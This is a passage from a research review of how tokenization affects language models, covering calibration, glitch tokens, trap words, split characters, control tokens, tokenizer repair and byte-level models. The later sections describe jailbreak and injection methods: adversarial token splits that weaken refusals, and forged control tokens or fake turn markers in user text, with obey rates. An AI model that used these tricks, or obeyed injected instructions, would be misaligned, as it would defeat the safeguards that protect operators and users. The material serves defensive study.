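The paper also claims more broadly that larger models often give wrong answers despite knowing the right one. The correct answer's first tokens had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16% of wrong answers from the smallest instruction-tuned models and 47% of those from the largest Llama. But in about 80% of these cases the model started with a correct token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model knew the answer was Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish the two names at this step.

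### Scoring multiple-choice questions

Competition between wordings was first a concern in multiple-choice tests that score the full text of each option. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If the test offers only "computer", any probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count towards that option, and a wrong option may score higher. To correct for this, the paper adjusts each option's score for how probable the option is given the task alone, without the particular question.

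*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the probability lost to strings outside the list of answer choices often can't change the result. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and all strings outside the list have a combined 0.10. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to the second option, it would reach only 0.40. The lost probability can change the result only if it is at least as large as the gap between the top two options.

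Many tests avoid competing wordings by asking for a letter, but the space before the letter then causes a problem. The prompt usually ends with "Answer:". An evaluator can look up the probability of " D", with the space included, or add a space to the prompt and look up "D". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 models and measured the expected calibration error (ECE). This measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

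ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over the groups m

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If a model gave every answer with 90% confidence and got 70% right, its ECE would be 20 percentage points. These are some of the results on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | ECE, "D" | ECE, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
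| Gemma 3 4B, base | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 57.4% | 57.8% | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Including the space in the answer token raised accuracy in all 15 models and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 12. It also moved Qwen2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B into first place. On another test, HellaSwag, it raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 11 points.

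Tokenization bias is a likely reason, because a prompt that ends in a space forces a token boundary where the tokenizer would not normally put one. Both methods gave identical results with numbered options, which supports this explanation, because Llama's tokenizer always separates a space from a digit and so both methods use the same tokens.

Another choice is whether to use a letter's raw probability or its share of the total probability of all the answer letters. If a model gives "B" 0.30, the other letters 0.10 together and words such as "The" 0.60, its raw confidence in B is 30%, but its normalized confidence is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that raw probabilities were misleading about calibration because they mostly reflected how likely the model was to answer with a letter at all. Normalizing them improved calibration.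 Neither version suits a model that reasons before answering, because both describe the first token rather than the final answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes.

### Answers of several tokens

When an answer has T tokens, its probability is the product of T numbers, none of them above 1, so longer answers tend to look less certain. Many confidence scores correct for this with the geometric mean:

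confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Scoring a name by the geometric mean of its token probabilities can overstate confidence when the tokenizer splits the name. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the first token of a four-token name and 0.99 to each later token, given the tokens before it. The product is 0.60 × 0.99³ = 0.58, which is close to the model's actual confidence in the name, but the geometric mean is 0.87. If the same name were a single token with a probability of 0.60, both scores would be 0.60, so splitting the name makes the model look much more confident under the geometric mean even though its confidence has barely changed.

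Researchers have criticized the correction for other reasons too. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls it ad hoc, and *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that sequence-level scores remain poorly calibrated even with it. On mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that it made two confidence scores worse at detecting wrong solutions. The length of a solution was itself a good predictor of errors, and the correction removed that information. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar problem with a score that multiplies the probabilities of selected tokens. It is unclear whether that score works because of the probabilities or the number of tokens.

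### Fragmentation and calibration error

*Mind the Gap* measures calibration error under two tokenizations, but the answer is a single letter in both. No published study seems to have measured expected calibration error for equally familiar names that take different numbers of tokens.

*How does a Language-Specific Tokenizer affect LLMs?* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on the same mostly Korean text. One copy kept Llama 2's tokenizer, which needed an average of 325 tokens for the Korean test sentences. The other used a tokenizer with added Korean tokens, which needed an average of 126. When predicting characters and words, the copy with the original tokenizer was more confident in its wrong answers.

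Seo and colleagues conclude that the extended tokenizer makes a model more cautious, but the evidence is weak. The copy with the original tokenizer was also more accurate on most of the tasks, and when the target was one token for both copies, the original-tokenizer copy was less confident in its errors. They did not measure expected calibration error (ECE). Part of the difference may come from measuring confidence one token at a time. Llama 2's tokenizer splits many Korean characters into three bytes. The second and third bytes may be easier to predict after the first, which would raise average confidence even if the character is wrong.

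Instruction tuning affects calibration much more than any difference in tokenization measured so far. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions about 22,000 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
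|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 9.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 4.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 1.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 6.6 | 37.1 |

The base and tuned versions of a model normally share a tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the increase. The chat format can't explain all of it either. In a separate comparison of three models, tuned versions given plain text to complete still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

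Fragmentation may still affect which errors pass the threshold. A four-token answer reaches a geometric mean of 0.95 if the model gives the first token a probability of only 0.81 and the other three a probability of 1. Confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose names are more likely to take several tokens. Huang and colleagues do not separate the results by the number of tokens in the answer.

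These results also limit what hallucination detectors can gain from combining different wordings. A method called semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the meanings vary. "Saint Basil's" and "St. Basil's" count as one answer, which removes the splitting problem. The method distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models, but 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, hardly better than guessing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the questions behind the tuned models' confident errors ten times, 68% of the errors were stable, meaning the model kept giving the same false name.

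## Strings built to exploit the tokenizer

Most glitch tokens cause errors because the model saw them too rarely in training. Well-trained tokens can also cause errors if the tokenizer splits the text in a misleading place, and people can write strings that make this happen. Some of these strings lead to wrong answers, and others make a model treat a user's text as part of the system's own instructions.

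### Trap words

A trap word is a vocabulary entry that appears by accident where two other words meet. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "movestable". A person can read it as "moves table", but a tokenizer may split it into "move" and "stable".

Spaces normally prevent this in English, so Wang and colleagues had to leave them out. Chinese has no spaces between words, so trap words occur in correctly written sentences. In one sentence about gambling, "slot machine" (老虎机) comes directly before "would feel" (会觉得), and the adjoining characters form the word for "opportunity" (机会).

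Wang and colleagues wrote 14 English and 44 Chinese sentences by hand, each with a question about the ambiguous words. They also had GPT-4 write Chinese sentences for 8,000 word pairs from the vocabulary of Qwen-7B, and kept 231. The table shows how often models from 2025 or earlier answered wrongly.

| Model | English, by hand | Chinese, by hand | Chinese, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 61% | 32% |
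| GPT-4 | 57% | 50% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 64% | – | – |
| Qwen-7B | – | 91% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | – | 80% | 40% |

These error rates don't measure how much the trap words reduce accuracy, because there are no results for the same questions with the words clearly separated. The 231 sentences had also passed a filter that favoured those that had already misled a model. The English set has only 14 items, and Llama 3 70B got nine wrong on the researchers' own machines and six wrong through an online service.

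The two Qwen models have the same Chinese vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues found that both had received the same misleading tokens for the sentences that only the larger one interpreted correctly. A stronger model can therefore often recover from a bad split. Some of the sentences would be confusing with any tokenizer. One contains "randomestically", for "ran domestically", and many human readers would probably see "random" first.

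### Characters cut in half

Byte-level BPE merges bytes without regard to character boundaries, so some vocabulary entries contain only part of a character. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted 1,224 of these incomplete tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 and 2,956 in that of Cohere's Command R.

Their example is the meaningless string "サーミ能". The third character, ミ, consists of the bytes E3, 83 and 9F. The tokenizer puts the first two at the end of one token and the last at the start of the next:

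- サー + E3 83
- 9F + 能

Two tokens may each be common in the training data but never appear next to each other. Jang and colleagues call such a pair an improbable bigram. They chose pairs whose tokens come from different writing systems, since such tokens probably never appear together in the training data. To exclude under-trained tokens, they ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only the better-trained half.

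They then asked five models from 2024 to repeat up to 100 of these strings, and counted a failure only if a model got the string wrong with all four prompts. For comparison, they used pairs of complete tokens with a similar amount of training. They also gave the models the original strings split between characters, for example as サー, ミ and 能.

| Model | Complete tokens | Improbable bigrams | Same strings, split between characters |
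|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

Four of the five models failed less often with the new splits, even though these were longer and no tokenizer would have produced them in training. Since the text stayed the same, the incomplete tokens must have caused most of the failures in Llama, Qwen and Mistral Nemo. Command R is an unexplained exception. Most of its strings combined Hebrew and Korean, but re-splitting strings of that kind reduced Llama's failures from 32 to 20 out of 38.

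Jang and colleagues tested whether models could copy these strings, not their factual accuracy, and few people would type them by accident. But a model that can't copy a string may corrupt a database entry, or fail to act against a user whose name it can't reproduce.

Developers can prevent most incomplete tokens by forbidding merges across character boundaries, but the single-byte tokens would remain. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer with fewer entries than Unicode has characters must either leave some characters out or allow invalid text.

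### Why refusals may be less robust than answers

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that splitting a harmful request into tokens in an unusual way can make a model less likely to refuse it. This is puzzling, because a model that can interpret a request well enough to answer it should also be able to detect that it is harmful.

They attribute the two abilities to very different amounts of training. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, in which the same word is split in many ways, and the model learns to connect each split with the word's meaning. Safety training comes later, uses much less data, and presents requests almost entirely in canonical tokens. The model may therefore learn to refuse the canonical version of a request without learning to refuse every version it understands.

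The explanation seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning makes ordinary answers robust to unusual splits. Instruction tuning is also brief and uses canonical tokens, yet its effects can evidently extend to other splits.

The difference may arise because a fluent answer requires only a general tendency to reply well, however the request is split, while a refusal depends on what the request says. A slightly distorted representation of the request could therefore change whether the model refuses. Neither study tests this directly.

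The studies also measure different things. Zheng and colleagues averaged over random splits, but safety depends on the worst ones. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles about the letters in words. The model solved 94% with canonical tokens and about 64% with random splits, but only 6.1% with the most harmful splits that a search could find. So a model can be fairly robust on average and still fail badly on selected splits, even when the questions are harmless.

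Ordinary answers are also less robust to non-canonical tokenization in some languages than in others. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three models on questions in 27 languages, with the text randomly split into tokens. Compared with canonical tokenization, scores fell by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Languages with more tokens per word tended to lose more. Most of the loss remained when the random splits had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical ones, so longer input was not the main cause. The tests did not include harmful requests, and it is unknown whether refusals are also less robust in these languages.

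### Re-encoding and cleaning input

Unusual splits reach a model only if someone can supply token IDs directly. A service can prevent this by accepting only text, which its own tokenizer then splits in the canonical way. But Geh and colleagues point out that some users need access to tokens, for example for fine-tuning.

A service that accepts token IDs can decode them to text and encode that text again. This restores the canonical split but can lose information, because different tokens may decode to the same string. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of such tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary, 121,995 in OLMo 2's and 309,862 in Llama 3's.

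The largest figure exceeds the size of Llama 3's vocabulary because it counts pairs, and n tokens with the same string form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A single group of about 790 tokens would produce it. Many of these tokens are probably incomplete, since software often displays any stray byte as the same replacement character. If so, re-encoding would rarely alter valid text.

Neither measure helps against trap words or improbable bigrams, because the tokenizer itself produces the harmful split from ordinary text. Jang and colleagues even used re-encoding to check that each of their strings would reach the model as the intended pair of tokens.

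Unicode normalization, which converts variants of a character to a standard form, helps with circled and decorative letters. But the benchmark by Altıntaş and colleagues also replaces the Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, which standard normalization leaves unchanged because it belongs to a different alphabet.

Some software removes suspicious characters. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, deletes invisible zero-width characters and characters that reverse the direction of text. It also labels lines that begin with words such as "system:" as user content. Deleting zero-width characters can damage legitimate text, since Persian spelling and some emoji need them. The framework's documentation contains no guarantee of a complete defense.

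### Keeping control tokens out of user text

Chat models use reserved control tokens to mark where a message begins, who wrote it, and which text came from a tool such as a search engine. Each control token has a written form, which is public for open models. If that written form appears in a user's message or a retrieved web page, the tokenizer may convert it into the real control token, in which case the model can't distinguish the forged boundary from a genuine one.

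*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers and found that all of them allowed this by default. The usual remedy is a setting that treats the written forms of special tokens as plain text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it turned on. The share was 85% for Qwen's tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

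The setting covers only tokens that the developer has labelled as special, and many developers don't label the markers for tool use and reasoning. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) describes the same limitation in OpenAI's tiktoken library. Gaps like this support Alqahtani and colleagues' recommendation to include the tokenizer in security tests.

Yang and colleagues propose encoding messages with a copy of the tokenizer that has no written forms for control tokens. The chat software inserts the real control tokens by ID, so no message can produce one, and every character the user wrote still reaches the model. Deleting the written forms from messages would also block forgeries, but programmers could no longer ask about them. On questions about text containing these forms, five models averaged 59.9% with the new method, 8.5% with ordinary tokenization and 2.2% with deletion.

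Preventing forged tokens does not necessarily prevent the attack. Yang and colleagues placed an unwanted instruction in the user's text and measured how often the models obeyed it:

| What came before the instruction | Ordinary tokenization | No forged tokens possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
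| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For the forged user turn, the control tokens themselves added about 7 percentage points, while text that merely looked like a boundary added 30. The defense made the forged system message more effective, possibly because the unwanted instruction then stayed inside the user's turn.

Control tokens mattered more when the system message told the model to treat the user's text as data. With this warning, Llama 3.1 8B followed a plain instruction 4.1% of the time but a forged user turn 98.3% of the time. The new method lowered the rate for forged turns to 50.0% in Llama and from 99.0% to 23.3% in Ministral 3 8B. The warning had no effect on gpt-oss-20B.

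### Training on varied splits

Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to tokenization. Steger and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with each training example split in ten random ways. Under the most harmful splits they could find, accuracy rose from 6.1% to as much as 69.6%. Accuracy with canonical tokens stayed about the same, and the model needed no extra computation when answering.

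Ghosh and Jyothi also recommend this kind of training, but their own results are less encouraging. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each repeated 30 times, and tested it in all 27 languages:

| Training | Canonical tokens | Random splits | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

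Varied splits made the model more accurate overall but left the relative loss almost unchanged. Much of the improvement also appeared when all 30 copies were identical, so that part came from repeated exposure to the questions.

The two studies used different tasks, and Steger and colleagues started from a much more fragile model. Neither study tested refusals. If Geh and colleagues are right about the cause, using varied splits in safety training should help, as should their proposal to make safety part of pretraining, but neither idea has been tested directly.

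### Hosted services and open-weight models

A company that hosts a model controls every step between the user's text and the model. It can accept text but not token IDs, normalize the text, keep control tokens out of messages, and change these rules when someone finds a weakness. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to a limited extent to closed models, many of which don't accept token IDs.

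The publisher of an open-weight model can recommend the same precautions but can't enforce them, because anyone who downloads the weights can replace or bypass the tokenizer. A business that offers an open model through its own website can still protect it against harmful messages and documents. When people run the model themselves, the only remaining protection is what the model learned in training, and they can change that too by fine-tuning it.

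## Repairing or replacing the tokenizer

A developer who finds a glitch token in a finished model can't simply change the vocabulary, because the network learned its weights for that vocabulary. The developer can still repair how the model handles individual tokens. A developer planning a new model can choose a tokenizer that causes fewer problems, or skip subword tokens and train the model on bytes.

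### Repairs inside the model

The earlier repair methods all change something inside the model. GlitchProber, the detector described above, also moves a glitch token's activations in the later layers into the range that normal tokens produce. GlitchEdit mixes the token's embedding with the embeddings of one to ten normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner keeps the original weights and adds a small trained module that switches on only for glitch tokens.

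In October 2026, Tang and colleagues compared these methods with their own, GlitchPatch, on ten open models. They counted a token as fixed if the model could then repeat it, spell it and count its characters.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 0.024% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 0.012% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a module | 70.7% | 0.046% |
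| GlitchPatch | Token IDs in the input | 85.1% | 0% |

The *GlitchProber* paper reported a repair rate of 50% on five models, using only the repetition task. When Tang and colleagues counted repetition alone, GlitchProber's rate was 22.9%, so the choice of task doesn't explain the difference. They tested different models, and the method may not transfer well to newer ones.

### Why deleting a merge rule breaks good tokens

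Models can often read a string correctly when it is encoded as different tokens, and GlitchPatch relies on this. In one example, a model described a fort-building game when given "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token. When the user typed "fort awesome", so that the string was encoded as ordinary tokens, the model gave the relevant answer, an icon library.

Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token keeps the token's parts separate, but it can also stop the tokenizer from building longer tokens that depend on that rule. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token and also a step in building "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on it.

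Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge of every glitch token in two models. Based on their percentages, this fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens and broke about 10,300 normal ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and fixed about 12,000 and broke about 14,200 in Qwen3.8-27B. Deleting earlier merges as well broke more normal tokens without reliably fixing more glitch tokens. In Qwen, the share of glitch tokens fixed rose from 41% to 44% when they went back one more step, then fell to 39% when they went back two.

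### How GlitchPatch chooses a new split

GlitchPatch edits the tokenizer's output without changing its merge rules. It looks up each token ID in a table of known glitch tokens and replaces any match with a sequence of other tokens that spell the same text. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token because that token isn't in the table.

To build the table, GlitchPatch considers every way to spell a glitch token with normal tokens from the whole vocabulary. Some strings have more than 50 such splits, so it first ranks them with a cheap score, where lower is better:

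J = Σ f(vⱼ) + 0.5 Σ f(vⱼ₋₁, vⱼ) + 0.02 (k − 1)

Here k is the number of tokens in the split, f(vⱼ) is the share of three short test prompts that the model fails for token vⱼ, and f(vⱼ₋₁, vⱼ) is the same share for two neighbouring tokens together. The score therefore favours short splits whose tokens the model handles well, both alone and side by side.

The eight best splits go on to full tests. GlitchPatch drops a split unless the model can repeat, spell and count the string correctly with it. It then compares the remaining splits with the original token on twelve other prompts:

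U = N_fixed / 12 − 2 N_broken / N_passed − 0.02 (k − 1) / 8

N_passed is the number of prompts the model passed with the original token. N_fixed is the number of failures the new split corrects, and N_broken is the number of new failures it causes. If the model passed four prompts with the original token, a three-token split that corrects seven failures and causes one new one scores 7/12 − 2/4 − 0.005, or about 0.08, just above the required 0.05. The one new failure lowers the score by 0.5, which nearly cancels the gain of about 0.58 from the seven corrections.

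The split with the highest score must also pass four new prompts. If it fails, GlitchPatch keeps the original token instead of trying the next-best split, since testing more splits would raise the chance that a poor one passes by luck.

### What GlitchPatch fixes

Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed between 80.5% and 91.0% of glitch tokens. The average share of the vocabulary that failed at least one task fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. GlitchPatch causes no regressions on text without glitch tokens, because the model receives exactly the same IDs as before. Replacing a token could still affect the words around it, but accuracy on questions about neighbouring words changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

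Smaller tokens reveal more letters, which might explain the improvement on the spelling and counting tasks. But GlitchPatch also fixed 82.2% of the tokens that failed the repetition task, which doesn't require knowledge of letters. The choice of pieces evidently matters, because splitting every glitch token into characters or bytes, with the same limit on added tokens, fixed only 32% to 36% in three models.

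The better evidence comes from tasks that GlitchPatch did not use in its search. Its replacements raised average accuracy on questions, copying and code from 45% to 68%; GlitchCleaner reached 58%. Tang and colleagues also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The original models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them, and the repaired models to 6.1%. The text was the same in both cases, so most of the unsafe responses depended on which tokens the model received.

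About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no alternative split, mostly because they are already very short. The table also works for only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after fine-tuning. Rebuilding it took 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight A100 processors. The method also requires control over the token IDs, which users of a text-only service don't have.

### Better tokenizers for new models

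Developers can prevent some glitch tokens by pruning rare vocabulary entries before training the model. This is safer than deleting merge rules later, because the model hasn't yet learned to depend on any token. The tokenizer can still use a fragment such as "rastructure" to build longer tokens, and split it wherever it would otherwise appear alone.

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) includes results for SaGe, a method that prunes a large starting vocabulary according to how well its tokens fit their contexts. When its starting vocabulary came from BPE, SaGe did better than ordinary BPE on four benchmarks and worse on five. These were general tests of language and reasoning, so they show little about whether pruning reduces glitch tokens.

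Another way to avoid under-trained tokens is to build the tokenizer from the same kind of text as the model's training data. The strongest evidence is the earlier comparison of GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX, whose training data matched the tokenizer's, had far fewer glitch tokens.

The tokenizer's training data also affects how many tokens it uses for each language. Meister trained pairs of tokenizers with the same rules, one on English text and one on a balanced mixture of languages. In one pair, the balanced data lowered the average from 9.4 tokens per word to 4.3 and halved the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality between languages, from 0.26 to 0.13. But Meister and colleagues' experiments with 31 languages, described earlier, showed that giving languages equal shares of the tokenizer's training data can worsen predictions for those with little text in the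 model's own training data.

BPE-dropout addresses a model's sensitivity to unfamiliar splits. During training, the tokenizer randomly skips some merges, so the model sees the same word split in several ways. The word "lowest" from the first section would usually become "low" and "est", but sometimes "lo", "w" and "est". This should also give leftover fragments some training, because they appear alone whenever the tokenizer skips the merge that would absorb them. BPE-dropout can't help with a username that never occurs in the model's training data.

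The fine-tuning experiments on varied splits by Steger and colleagues and by Ghosh and Jyothi, described earlier, had mixed results. Training on varied splits from the beginning might work better, but it would make the training sequences longer.

SuperBPE, which lets merges cross spaces, mainly addresses long sequences and high token premiums. Arnett and colleagues found that it reduces both, but they did not train language models with it. SuperBPE could make tokenization bias more common. If "New York" is one token, a prompt ending in "New" stops partway through that token, even though "New" is a complete word.

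Parity-aware BPE is designed to treat languages more fairly. Ordinary BPE merges the most frequent pair in the whole sample, which favours the language with the most text. For each merge, parity-aware BPE finds the language with the worst compression and chooses the pair that shortens its text the most. If a passage takes 100 tokens in English and 180 in Hindi, the next merge is the one that most shortens the Hindi text. This should equalize token counts across languages, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be equally accurate in them.

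### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes has no subword vocabulary, so it has no rare subword tokens to mishandle. ByT5, a Google model from 2022, was an early example. Its sequences are about four times as long as they would be with subword tokens, as is also the case when a model reads single characters.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byte Latent Transformer* that more efficient attention doesn't solve this problem in large models, because most of the computation takes place in feed-forward networks, which run at every position. Their model, BLT, groups bytes into patches. A small network reads the bytes, a large network runs once per patch, and another small network writes the output bytes. Unlike tokens, patches don't have to come from a fixed list.

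BLT uses a separate model of 100 million parameters to decide where patches begin. This model predicts the next byte, and a new patch starts wherever the entropy of the prediction exceeds a threshold. For example, the first letter of the answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?" is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy to predict after "M". The large network therefore runs where the next byte is most uncertain.

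In another example, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" forms one patch and the rest of the name forms the next. An unknown author's name would be less predictable, so it would probably still be split into more patches than a famous one, but it would also get more computation. BLT's boundaries depend only on earlier bytes, so the continuation of a prompt can't change how the prompt is grouped.

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which learns the boundaries together with the rest of the model. It compares the hidden states of neighbouring bytes:

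pₜ = ½ (1 − qₜ · kₜ₋₁ / (‖qₜ‖ ‖kₜ₋₁‖))

Here qₜ is computed from the current byte's hidden state and kₜ₋₁ from the previous byte's, using a learned matrix for each. The value of pₜ is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk starts where pₜ is at least 0.5.

A yes-or-no decision about where to place a boundary is hard to train because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the decision. H-Net therefore blends chunks with uncertain boundaries into earlier ones, which lets training adjust the boundaries gradually. A separate term in the training objective keeps the average chunk near a chosen length. A two-level H-Net groups the chunks again before passing them to the main network.

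### Bytes and subwords at equal cost

Hwang and colleagues trained the following models on the same text with about the same amount of computation:

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy on seven tests | HellaSwag with altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model (GPT-2's tokenizer) | 1.3 billion | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| H-Net, one level | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 38.6% |
| H-Net, two levels | 1.6 billion | 58.2% | 40.9% |

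Most of the gain in robustness was on text with altered capitalization. On text in all capitals, the two-level H-Net scored 61.7% and the subword model 43.0%. When letters were missing, the H-Net scored only 34.7% and the subword model 30.7%. This fits the earlier evidence on typos, since dropping letters removes information from the text and capitalizing them doesn't.

Pagnoni and colleagues compared BLT with a subword model that used Llama 3's tokenizer. Both models had 8 billion parameters and used the same amount of training computation. BLT averaged 61.1% on seven tests, and the subword model averaged 60.0%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, BLT scored slightly lower, with 57.4% to the subword model's 58.1%. BLT also used more patches during testing than during training, which improved its scores but required more computation.

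On altered HellaSwag questions, BLT scored 64.3% and the subword model 56.9%. Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on 16 times as much data, also scored 64.3%, so more training can provide some of the same robustness. BLT was much better than the subword model at translating Bengali into English (12.7 points to 4.7) but worse at translating English into Thai (7.7 to 10.5).

Results from 2026 are less favourable to bytes when training compute is held constant. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) fed single bytes to an ordinary network without grouping them into patches. Their byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters. At equal training compute, however, the subword models were always better, even though only the byte models used two extra techniques that improve training. The byte models did much better on CUTE, a test of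 spelling and editing words, scoring 99.6% at one billion parameters compared with 76.4% for the subword models.

Wang and colleagues also found that a byte model learns to group bytes into larger units. When it copied text without spaces, attention in the middle layers concentrated near the ends of words. When the researchers averaged the hidden states within groups of about four bytes in 7 of the model's 28 layers, accuracy stayed close to normal. A byte model still has to combine pieces into words, much as a subword model does with a split name.

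In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) made one of the few direct comparisons of factual recall in subword and byte models. They trained one model of each type, with about 350 million parameters each, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The subword model answered 16.5% of factual questions correctly, and the byte model answered 7.0%. After equal fine-tuning on a character test, the byte model scored higher, at 53.7% compared with 40.0%. The study compared only one pair of small models, and its byte model used fixed four-byte patches, which Hwang and colleagues had found to work worse than learned patches.

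The comparison also shows that an evaluation can favour the wrong model. When both models scored the same passages of program code with the same preceding text, the subword model needed 0.60 bits per byte. When Maliyawala and Lisal gave it longer passages than it had seen in training, the figure rose to 0.84, which would have made the byte model appear better.

*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a successor to this line of work, reports a more favourable result, in which a byte model with 680 million parameters outperformed a Llama 3.2 model with 1.5 billion. Parameter counts alone don't show whether the two models take the same compute to train or run.

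### Converting a subword model to bytes

Training a leading model from scratch on bytes would be expensive, so some researchers convert existing models instead. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. They first trained the new parts to reproduce the old tokenizer's boundaries and the original model's predictions, then trained the whole model on bytes.

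The converted model's score on character tasks rose from 56.0% to 75.1%, partly because its training included examples of such tasks. Its mathematics average fell from 55.3% to 48.9%, and its *Jeopardy!* score from 60.3% to 56.8%. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the additional training itself, not to the use of bytes.

*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) went further by removing patches. It reduced Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued training the model. The table shows results without step-by-step reasoning.

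| Test | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| Editing English text (CUTE) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Swapping Chinese characters | 13.0% | 50.5% |
| Finding Chinese characters that sound alike | 96.5% | 57.5% |

The byte version became better at editing text but lost knowledge about Chinese characters. In the original model, most Chinese characters had been part of a token with a learned embedding. The new model had to learn to recognize each one from three bytes. Partway through training, it couldn't translate any of 12 English technical terms into Chinese, yet it could explain all 12 in Chinese when the question included the English name. After more training on Chinese text, it translated all 12, so changing the tokens had made the knowledge inaccessible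 without erasing it.

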